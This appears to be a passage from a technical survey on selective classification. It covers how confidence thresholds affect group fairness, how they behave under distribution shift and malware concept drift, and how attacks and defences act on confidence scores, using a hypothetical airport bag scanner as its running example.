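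Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed margin, which equals the confidence when a prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. A threshold t accepts only predictions with margins above t or below −t. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 90% | 40% |
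| Predictions accepted | 62% | 33% |
| Accuracy among accepted predictions | 98% | 32% |

Most of group B's curve lies below zero, so the threshold removes a larger share of its correct predictions than of its errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric shapes, rejection raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Group B also has more of its predictions rejected. At a passport gate, members of group B would wait for an officer more often and still face more errors in the gate's automatic decisions.

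As a remedy, they tested training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss of the group with the highest loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. This made the groups' accuracies more similar before any rejection, and the worst group's accuracy then rose steadily as the classifier rejected more inputs. Small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires a group label for each training example, but not for the inputs the classifier later receives.

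O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that confidence thresholds reject members of small groups most often because a classifier has little data about them. In Adult, a dataset of personal records, 37% of non-white people belong to subgroups of 25 or fewer people with identical recorded traits, compared with 9% of white people. Their classifier uses larger, overlapping groups to decide cases from small groups. It abstains only when the evidence contradicts both possible answers, as when exactly half of 100 people with identical records have the trait it predicts.

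On three datasets, this classifier was more accurate than the standard ones on the subgroups it made predictions for. That comparison favours it, since it could skip the hardest subgroups. It also works only with categorical data, such as age bands and occupations, so it can't process X-ray images or faces.

An average error rate can hide these gaps, so an operator has to test each group separately. The 3/n rule applies to each group, so to show an error rate below 1% for ten groups, the operator needs about 300 error-free accepted cases from each, or 3,000 in total. The smallest groups will take the longest to reach 300.

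## Error detection when the environment changes

The airport in the last section used bags scanned by its own machines to choose its threshold and test its error limit. Both steps depend on later bags resembling those. But machines, luggage and weapons change, and people who write malicious software change it to escape detection.

### Three kinds of change

A bag scanner can meet three kinds of change, and each causes errors in its own way:

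- Known classes can look different, for example after the airport buys a new X-ray machine or when passengers pack thick winter coats. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- New classes can appear, such as the hand grenade in the first section. Any label the scanner gives such a bag is wrong.
- Known classes can become more or less common, which is called label shift. Suppose the share of armed visitors to the building in the earlier example rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The detector works exactly as before, but the share of its alerts that are real rises from 1% to 9%, and ten times as many guns get past it.

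Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) describe another possible change in *Transcending Transcend*. A new family of malicious apps may have the same recorded features as harmless ones, so the correct label for those features changes. Malware researchers usually call all of these changes "concept drift" because it is hard to tell how many errors each one causes.

### A threshold that no longer fits

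Suppose the scanner mislabels 200 of 10,000 bags, and its threshold accepts 95% of the correct predictions and 30% of the errors. The airport then installs a new X-ray machine, and the scanner mislabels 1,000 bags instead. The table shows the result with the old threshold, first if the scores behave as before and then if the new images also raise all the scores, so that the threshold accepts 98% of correct predictions and 50% of errors:

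| | Correct predictions accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted | Bags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 9,310 | 60 | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| New machine | 8,550 | 300 | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| New machine, higher scores | 8,820 | 500 | 5.4% | 6.8% |

The scores separate correct predictions from errors equally well in all three cases, so AUROC is the same. But an airport that stayed within a 1% limit on the old machine far exceeds it on the new one.

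A stricter threshold can fix this. If it accepts 80% of the correct predictions and 7% of the errors, the error rate among accepted predictions on the new machine falls to just under 1%, but staff must review 27% of the bags. The airport needs labelled bags from the new machine to find that threshold.

### When the ranking fails too

Raising the threshold helps only if errors still tend to have lower scores than correct predictions. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested CADE on Android apps from 2021 to 2024. CADE assigns low confidence to apps far from the centre of their class, but the errors were concentrated close to the centres, where the assigned confidence was highest. Malware that imitates harmless apps would produce this pattern.

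Rejection then raises the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose the scanner mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 bags and a threshold accepts 60% of the correct predictions but 80% of the errors. The error rate among accepted predictions is 12.9%, compared with 10% if the airport accepted every prediction.

### Rejecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs

An operator wants to reject both a knife that the scanner labels "clear" and a grenade that it was never trained to recognize. As earlier sections showed, scores designed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as the grenade, are often poor at finding ordinary errors, such as the mislabeled knife. Such a score can look better at separating the grenade from ordinary bags simply because it rises for the ordinary bags that the scanner mislabels, which lets those errors pass.

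Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured this conflict. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on nine collections of foreign images, from unfamiliar animals to random noise. They also proposed a combined score, SIRC. The table shows what each score accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of correct predictions:

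| Score | Errors on known classes accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% |

The energy score catches more foreign images than the MSP but misses many more ordinary errors. If the two kinds of bad input are equally harmful, energy beats the MSP only when foreign images make up more than about 69% of them, while SIRC beats it once they make up more than about 12%.

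SIRC starts from an uncertainty u, either the entropy or 1 − MSP, and multiplies it by a factor that grows when the image's features look unfamiliar:

score = −u × (1 + exp((a − s) / σ))

Here s is a familiarity score computed from the features, σ is its standard deviation on ordinary images, and a is three standard deviations below the average of s. In the table, s is minus the size of a residual like the one CANARY uses.

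For a typical image, the factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks typical images almost exactly as u does. For an image five standard deviations less familiar than average, the factor is 8.4. A bag this unfamiliar with an MSP of 0.95 scores −0.42, about the same as a typical bag with an MSP of 0.60. The operator can set a and σ using only ordinary images, without guessing what foreign ones will look like.

Xia and Bouganis found that adding the two scores, as an earlier method does, loses much more of the ability to detect ordinary errors than SIRC does. But if rounding makes the MSP exactly 1, as FD-Shifts showed can happen, then 1 − MSP is zero and SIRC's score stays at its maximum, however strange the features are.

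About 5 of the 13 percentage points that SIRC gains over the MSP on foreign images come from using entropy. SIRC lowers the share of images accepted from 56.8% to 4.9% for random noise, but only from 59.7% to 58.9% for new classes that resemble the known ones. A new weapon that looks like an ordinary object in an X-ray image is closer to these new classes than to random noise.

### Testing malware detectors in time order

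Malware detection offers the best-documented case of gradual change, because large collections record when each app appeared. Researchers had reported nearly perfect detection of Android malware, with F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms in a number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × detected / (2 × detected + missed + false alarms)

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that such scores came from unrealistic tests. The usual method splits a collection at random, so a detector may train on one variant of a malware family from 2016 and then face another variant from 2015. In use, it has no access to the future. They set three rules for a fair test:

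- All training apps must be older than all test apps.
- In each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same time. Otherwise a detector can do well by recognising which version of Android an app was written for.
- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, about 10% for Android. A test with 90% malware has few harmless apps that could cause false alarms, which inflates F1.

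Under these rules, the F1 of Drebin, a detector that examines features such as the permissions an app requests, fell from 0.91 to 0.58. The F1 of a second detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps, training on 2014 and testing on the next four years. They summarised each detector by its area under time (AUT), which is essentially its average monthly F1:

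AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (F1ₖ + F1ₖ₊₁) / 2

The sum runs over neighbouring pairs of the N months. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms, so most of its errors were in apps it labelled harmless, which nobody investigates.

Other file types change more slowly. A Windows malware detector had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and a PDF detector had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks, though ten weeks may be too short for much to change.

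### Rejecting unfamiliar apps

Transcend, a method from 2017, tries to notice when a malware detector is out of date by checking whether each new app fits the class that the detector assigns to it. Barbero and colleagues turned it into a more practical version, Transcendent. For Drebin, it works as follows:

1. Measure how close the new app lies to the boundary between "harmless" and "malicious". Closer apps fit their class less well.
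2. Compute a p-value, the share of known apps of the predicted class that lie at least as close to the boundary. If 20 of 1,000 known harmless apps do, the p-value is 0.02.
3. Reject the prediction if the p-value is below a threshold. Each class has its own threshold, chosen on old data to give the best F1 among accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

The p-values come from conformal prediction, which assumes that new examples resemble old ones. Transcendent treats a very low p-value as evidence that this assumption has failed.

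The original Transcend retrained the detector once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time in this test. One version of Transcendent holds back a single part of the training data for computing p-values and takes 11.5 hours. Another divides the data into ten parts, trains ten detectors and accepts a prediction if most of them do. Barbero and colleagues tested both on apps from 2015 to 2018. They also tried thresholds on the detector's own probabilities:

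| Method | AUT without rejection | AUT among accepted apps |
|---|---|---|
| p-values, single split | 0.440 | 0.762 |
| p-values, ten-way vote | 0.483 | 0.950 |
| Probabilities, single split | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| Probabilities, ten-way vote | 0.455 | 0.532 |

The advantage of the p-values more likely comes from where each method places its thresholds than from better ranking. Within each predicted class, a p-value from a single split ranks apps by their distance from the boundary, and the detector's probability should rank them in much the same order.

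Barbero and colleagues also report an F1 of zero among the rejected apps for the single split, and conclude that the detector would have misclassified all of them. But an F1 of zero shows only that the detector caught no malware among the rejected apps, because F1 ignores harmless apps correctly labeled harmless. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, or about 39,000 over four years. Kan and colleagues counted about 16,500 errors by Drebin in total on almost the same collection. If the detector made a similar number of errors here, more than half of the rejected apps had the right label.

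### Rejection compared with fresh labels

Kan and colleagues also ran the single-split version of Transcendent, and it helped Drebin much less than in the earlier test. They compared it with active learning, in which people label the apps the detector is least sure about and the developer retrains it every month:

| Strategy for Drebin | Apps labelled | Apps rejected | AUT over 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
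| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| Rejection with Transcendent | 0 | 29,391 | 0.537 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0 | 0.632 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.763 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.794 |

It is unclear why rejection raised AUT by 0.32 in one study and by 0.04 in the other. Kan and colleagues used only Drebin's 10,000 most informative features, but this hardly changed Drebin's performance without rejection. Rejection had a larger effect on DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, raising its AUT from 0.489 to 0.613.

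Labelling about 42 apps a month improved Drebin more than rejecting about 610 a month. The two strategies work together, since inspecting a rejected app produces a label that the developer can use for retraining. *DRMD* (2025), a method that trains a detector to classify and reject at the same time, treats rejection and active learning as similar enough to use one selection rule for both. Labelling every app would take 138 labels a day, and Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can manage 80.

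Retraining alone doesn't keep confidence scores reliable. Herzog and colleagues tested ten Android detectors over 30 months, with people labelling between 50 and 400 apps a month for retraining. On their main dataset, every detector's F1 still declined over time. At each labelling budget, the detector with the highest F1 was not the one that ranked its errors best, as measured by excess AURC. Rejecting the apps with the lowest confidence scores lowered F1 among the accepted apps for most detectors, but raised it for all four versions of Transcendent tested.

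However, a lower F1 doesn't always mean more errors. Suppose a detector catches 80 malicious apps, misses 20 and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.84. If it then rejects 30 of the apps it had caught, five it had missed and five false alarms, F1 falls to 0.83 even though accepted errors fall from 30 to 20. The excess AURC results are better evidence about the ranking. The decline over time also depends on the data, and was mild or absent on three older datasets.

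### What happens to statistical guarantees

After the environment changes, a limit calculated with the last section's methods may still hold, but it is no longer guaranteed. An operator can recover part of the guarantee in three ways.

Reweighting counts each old example according to how common its kind has become:

weight = frequency in new data / frequency in old data

Suppose the airport tested 1,000 accepted bags. The classifier had misclassified 8 of the 800 bags without winter coats and 10 of the 200 with coats, an error rate of 1.8%. In winter, half of the accepted bags contain coats, so bags without coats get a weight of 0.625 and bags with coats get 2.5. The estimated error rate becomes 3%. The airport doesn't need to label any new bags, only to count how many accepted bags contain coats. But the uneven weights make the estimate less precise, as if it came from about 640 bags instead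 of 1,000.

Rabanser and Papernot list this kind of weighting among the remedies for losses caused by distribution shift. It works only if bags of each kind are as hard to classify as before and the old data contains every kind. For example, if the old data contains no bags with hand grenades, weighting can't correct for their absence.

Another option is to adjust the threshold after every input:

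new threshold = old threshold + η × (e − α)

Here α is the limit on accepted errors as a share of all inputs, η is a small step size, and e is 1 if the system accepted a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.001 and η = 0.01, each accepted error raises the threshold by about 0.01, and it takes about 1,000 inputs without another to bring it back down.

This rule guarantees a limit on accepted errors without any assumption about the data. Summing the threshold updates shows that the number of accepted errors, minus α times the number of inputs, equals the threshold's net change divided by η. The threshold cannot rise above 1 + η, because confidence scores are at most 1, so once the threshold passes 1 the system accepts nothing and makes no accepted errors. Starting from 0.90 with η = 0.01, the threshold can rise by at most 0.11, which allows at most 0.11 / 0.01 = 11 errors beyond α times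 the number of inputs. Over 100,000 bags, the scanner therefore accepts at most 100 + 11 = 111 errors, however much the bags change.

However, the scanner may meet this limit by rejecting nearly everything, and its errors may all occur on a single day. The rule also needs the correct label of every accepted bag before the next one arrives. If nobody discovers a missed gun, the system records it as a correct prediction and lowers the threshold.

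The most dependable remedy is to repeat the last section's procedure on newly labelled data from the new conditions. This restores the full guarantee until the conditions change again.

Herzog and colleagues reset their thresholds every month without labels, using recent scores to keep the number of rejected apps near a quota. This controls the reviewers' workload but not the error rate. In the earlier table, the new machine raised the share of rejected bags from 6.3% to 11.5%. Lowering the threshold until the share fell to 6.8% would raise the number of accepted errors from 300 to 500.

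### A robot study on unseen tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often guarantees still hold after conditions change. The robots use models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network, VLA-TuG, monitors the model's internal activity and raises an alarm when it predicts that the robot will fail.

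The alarm threshold had to satisfy two limits at once with 90% confidence: a maximum share of successful attempts that set off an alarm, and a minimum share of failures for which the alarm came in time. If no threshold met both limits on the calibration data, the method certified none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the limits.

On tasks like those used for calibration, both limits held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the early-detection limit in 57% to 90%. Each setting had only seven to ten certified runs, so 86% means six out of seven. The mathematical guarantee does not cover unseen tasks, as Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge.

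An existing method that capped only false alarms met its target in at most 21% of the runs on unseen tasks. Part of the difference between this method and VLA-TuG may be because VLA-TuG set no threshold in the runs where calibration was hardest, while the existing method always set one.

Even if both limits hold, an alarm is less likely to be real when failures become rarer, for the same reason that most gun alerts are false. Suppose the limits allow false alarms on at most 20% of successful attempts and require timely alarms for at least 70% of failures. Then at least 78% of alarms are real when half of the attempts fail, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 16% when one attempt in 20 fails.

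### Monitoring when labels arrive late or never

The most direct way to detect a change is to monitor the error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this requires immediate labels, which malware analysts rarely have. Antivirus programs can take about a year to settle on whether an app is malicious, according to research that Kan and colleagues cite.

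An operator can instead compare the inputs themselves. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests three ways of doing this, so that a developer retrains a detector when the data changes instead of waiting for errors. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, is based on a measure of similarity between two files:

MMD² = similarity within old data + similarity within new data − 2 × similarity between old and new

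Each term is an average over pairs of files. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each collection but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. If the two collections come from the same source, the result should be close to zero.

Such a test detects changes in the inputs but doesn't show whether the classifier now makes more errors. New suitcase designs could trigger it without affecting the scanner's accuracy. A single new kind of weapon among 100,000 bags would barely change the averages.

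The share of rejected inputs is easier to track. In the tests by Barbero and colleagues, it rose each year as Drebin became less accurate. But the share can also stay nearly constant while errors become much more common. In the example with higher scores on the new machine, it rose only from 6.3% to 6.8%, while the error rate among accepted bags rose more than eightfold.

Regular audits of accepted predictions would catch that change. If officers open 100 randomly chosen accepted bags a day, over three days they should find about two errors at the old error rate of 0.6% and about 16 at the new rate of 5.4%.

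Missed weapons are too rare for random audits to find, so the operator has to keep repeating the tests with dummy weapons and add new designs as they become known. The operator also has to record the share of dummy weapons missed and the confidence scores of those misses.

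## Attacks on the confidence score

Every method described so far relies on errors having lower confidence scores than correct predictions. This tends to hold when no attacker chooses the inputs, because most ordinary errors lie near the border between two classes. An attacker who can alter an image enough to change its label can often keep altering it past the border until the new label has a high confidence score. A new X-ray machine may also raise the scores of errors, though unintentionally.

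The experiments in this section change digital images directly, usually by no more than a few of the 255 steps between black and white. A malware author has similar control over a file, but a smuggler controls only what is in the bag and how it is packed, so the results are closer to a worst case for a bag scanner.

### Three aims

An attacker can have three different aims:

- Making wrong predictions look certain lets a knife labelled "clear" pass without a review.
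- Making right predictions look doubtful sends harmless bags to the reviewers until they can no longer keep up.
- Disturbing the ranking while every label stays the same makes the scores useless, and an operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested such attacks on a ResNet-50 that recognises German traffic signs. The attacks changed no labels, so accuracy stayed at 97.2%:

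| Effect of the attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.980 | 0.019 |
| Lowers every score | 0.591 | 0.396 |
| Raises every score | 0.998 | 0.029 |
| Lowers the scores of right predictions, raises those of wrong ones | 0.597 | 0.419 |

Confidence averaged 0.591, so at least a third of the signs must have scored below a threshold of 0.90. Raising every score barely affected the expected calibration error (ECE), because nearly all the predictions were right. But for the average to reach 0.998, the wrong predictions must have averaged more than 0.9. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the same attack improved the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028. Monitoring calibration is therefore a poor way to detect this attack, which is the one that matters most in security work.

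Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, had already shown that an attacker can almost completely reverse a classifier's confidence ranking of its predictions. They attacked EfficientNet-B0, which correctly classifies 77.7% of ImageNet images. Changing each pixel by at most 0.005, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), raised its AURC from 0.069 to 0.553. Random scores would give about 0.22, and the worst possible ranking, with every error above every correct prediction, would give 0.558. After the attack, almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

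Switching to another confidence score gave little protection. Under attack, the AURC of an ensemble of ten networks rose from 0.063 to 0.511. For a SelectiveNet trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.12% to 7.96% at 65% coverage. That network is wrong on 5.2% of all images, so nearly all of its errors were among the accepted predictions.

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that their attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong. Smugglers know what is in their own bags. They cannot lower the scores of other passengers' bags, but they only need to raise their own bag's score to get past a threshold.

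Software that looks for altered inputs may miss these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested the SpectralDefense detector on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 1.00 against two standard attacks on labels. The AUROC fell to 0.71 when they adapted one of these attacks to lower confidence instead, and to 0.52 when they adapted it to raise confidence. For the other attack, the AUROC was 0.75 for the version that lowers confidence and 0.94 for the version that raises it.

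### Adversarial training

The standard defence against attacks on labels is adversarial training, which also underlies Radius Aware Training. For each training image x with label y, the developer finds the small change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower that loss:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training also protects confidence scores. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 and saw no significant gain, although their figures show some benefit against very small changes to the image. With changes of at most 0.0005, its AURC was 0.145, compared with 0.292 for the ordinary network. With changes ten times as large, the two networks were about equal, at 0.570 and 0.553. However, the smaller change is only an eighth of one brightness step and would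 disappear if the attacker had to save the image as an ordinary file.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that the training does help. To make a right prediction look doubtful, an attacker has to move it towards the border with another class, and adversarial training makes this harder. It also makes networks underconfident. In their analysis of a classifier with two classes, p is the true probability of a class and β is how far an attacker can shift the network's estimate. The estimate that minimises the training loss is then:

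p − β × (2p − 1)

If p is 0.90 and β is 0.10, the network learns to output a confidence of 0.82. An attacker must therefore raise the score further to make an error look certain.

They then measured how far an attacker could move the entropy of each prediction in 23 adversarially trained networks. Excluding one result they consider unreliable, the average gap between the lowest and highest entropy on CIFAR-10 was between 0.34 and 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 2.30. But they didn't test an ordinary network, so it is unclear how much adversarial training limits the attacker. Even a shift of 0.34 can be enough to give an error a higher confidence score than a correct prediction.

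The networks were less reliable on images from unfamiliar classes. When the attack raised the networks' confidence on these images, the AUROC for distinguishing them from images of familiar classes fell from 0.818 to 0.642 for one network and from 0.840 to 0.348 for another.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, did compare the two kinds of training. The table gives a version of the ECE whose bins all hold the same number of predictions, before and after the most damaging of four attacks on confidence:

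| Dataset and training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.037 | 0.472 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 0.090 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.207 | 0.256 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training prevented most of the damage. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated before any attack than the ordinary network was under attack.

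The defence also reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 88% to 79% in tests on CIFAR-100 by Obadinma and colleagues. An attack still raised the defended network's ECE to 0.431, compared with 0.606 for the undefended network. The researchers' own post-hoc correction, compression scaling, reduced the ECE under attack to 0.218 without affecting accuracy. It moves low scores into a higher, narrower range, which appears to keep the predictions in the same order. If so, an error that the attack has ranked above correct predictions stays above them.

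### Accuracy under attack and error detection

A network can become harder to fool and worse at ranking its errors. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six existing forms of adversarial training with their own, EV-AT, on the CIFAR datasets. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for standard adversarial training, a newer method called IKL-AT, and EV-AT. The AUROC figures are approximate and come from applying the formula by Traub and colleagues to the reported accuracy and AUGRC:

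| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

IKL-AT was right more often under attack than standard adversarial training, but it ranked its errors less well. EV-AT avoided most of this loss. Its network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and training keeps these amounts similar for an image and its altered copy. Averaged over clean and attacked images and four ways of varying the training images, EV-AT's AUGRC was 0.065, compared with 0.077 for the best older method.

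Surprisingly, all three networks ranked their errors better under attack, probably because the attack targeted labels and could stop as soon as a label changed, leaving the error near the decision boundary with a low confidence score. Sournac and colleagues write that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack, but these figures suggest that the main problem is the number of errors, almost half of all images. These tests did not include an attack aimed at EV-AT's confidence score itself.

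### Attackers who know the defence

A vendor who tests a defence only against a weak attack may think it works and greatly underestimate the danger. Under the same limit of 0.005 per pixel, an attacker who could see only EfficientNet-B0's predicted labels raised its AURC to 0.185, about a third of the 0.553 that an attacker with full knowledge achieved.

Another example is the result that Ledda and colleagues marked as unreliable. The entropy of their top-ranked network moved by an average of 0.149, less than half as much as that of the next network. But the top network's design is known to obstruct the kind of search they used to find damaging changes. A different search might succeed, so the low figure does not show that the network is safe.

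Combining networks does not fully protect against these attacks either. Obadinma and colleagues built an attack against a Vision Transformer and applied it to the average of that network and a ResNet-50. The average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708, even though they had not designed the attack for the ResNet-50. An attacker who knew about both networks could presumably do more damage.

Of these studies, the one by Ledda and colleagues comes closest to a proper test, because they attacked each network with full knowledge of it and targeted its entropy directly. However, they used the same attack on all 23 networks and caution that it was not exhaustive. A stricter test would use a new attack designed against each defence.

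### Certified bounds

Certification proves that no change up to a certain size can do more than a stated amount of harm, instead of searching for a stronger attack. The usual method for large networks, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the results. It gives a radius R within which no change can alter the combined prediction's label, and lower and upper limits on the confidence. Because the limits are based on random samples, they hold with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%.

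Suppose the smoothed bag scanner is right about one bag and wrong about another:

| Prediction | Confidence | Lowest under attack | Highest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the scanner normally rejects the wrong prediction, but an attacker might get it accepted by raising its confidence score to 0.75. At a threshold of 0.78, no attack within the radius can change either decision. The guarantee does not correct the wrong label or help detect errors that already had high confidence.

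Emde and colleagues extended these limits from single predictions to the calibration of a whole test set. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The worst case has every right prediction at its lower limit l and every wrong one at its upper limit u:

worst Brier score = (1/n) × [ Σ over right predictions (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong predictions u² ]

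For the two bags, the Brier score is 0.185 without an attack, and Emde and colleagues proved that an attack can raise it no higher than 0.301. Their bound on the ECE is only approximate. Finding the worst case means deciding which bin each prediction falls into, and their search may miss the worst arrangement, so the true worst case could be higher than they report.

They also trained networks on the changes that damage calibration most. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the approximate worst-case ECE from 0.109 to 0.100 for a radius of 0.05 and from 0.56 to 0.47 for a radius of 1. The larger radius allows a change of about 4.6 brightness steps in every pixel. Even after this training, the guarantee at that size is too loose to be very useful, and the networks were certifiably right on only 35% to 38% of images. On ImageNet, the training made only a 1% to 2% difference.

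Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would mean 60 million predictions an hour for a scanner that handles 600 bags an hour. And a smuggler who repacks a bag changes the image by far more than any of these radii.

### Operators who fake uncertainty

The attacker may also be the organisation that runs the classifier. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants, but would risk a discrimination case by refusing them openly, could make its model report low confidence for them and send them into a slow review that most will abandon. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can do this without making the model less accurate.

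In one test, an attack lowered a credit model's confidence for people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% afterwards, so an audit of accuracy would not detect it. In another test, a CIFAR-100 image classifier became less confident about willow trees but still classified 92% of them correctly.

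A calibration check reveals the manipulation, because the predictions are right much more often than their confidence implies. For the willows, the gap between accuracy and confidence in the affected bin was 0.58. The check has to examine each bin separately, since a small group has little effect on the average. The credit model's overall ECE rose only to 0.029, but the gap in the affected bin was 0.11.

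An auditor who simply asked for the model's confidence scores could receive invented ones, and the provider may not want to hand over the model. Confidential Guardian solves both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data:

1. The provider commits to a model, which fixes its weights without disclosing them.
2. The auditor supplies reference examples with known labels.
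3. For each example, the provider proves that the probabilities came from the committed model.
4. The provider proves whether the gap between accuracy and average confidence is within a public limit in every bin.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. A pass shows that the committed model is calibrated to within the limit on the reference examples. Showing that the same model handled a particular applicant would require a further proof for that prediction. A pass also gives no information about groups missing from the reference examples. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the reference set, the manipulation became much harder to detect. It is also harder to detect when a provider lowers confidence only slightly, although the provider then gains less.

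Failing the audit does not prove bad intent. Ordinary training can leave a network underconfident, as happened with ConvNeXt, and so can adversarial training. Either kind of network could fail a strict limit without any tampering. An honest operator can often fix this with temperature scaling before the audit, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

The proof takes more time and communication for larger models. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per example for the small credit model. For a ResNet-50 that estimates age from faces, Rabanser and colleagues report 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per example. Auditing that model on 1,000 faces would take nearly four days on the same machine.
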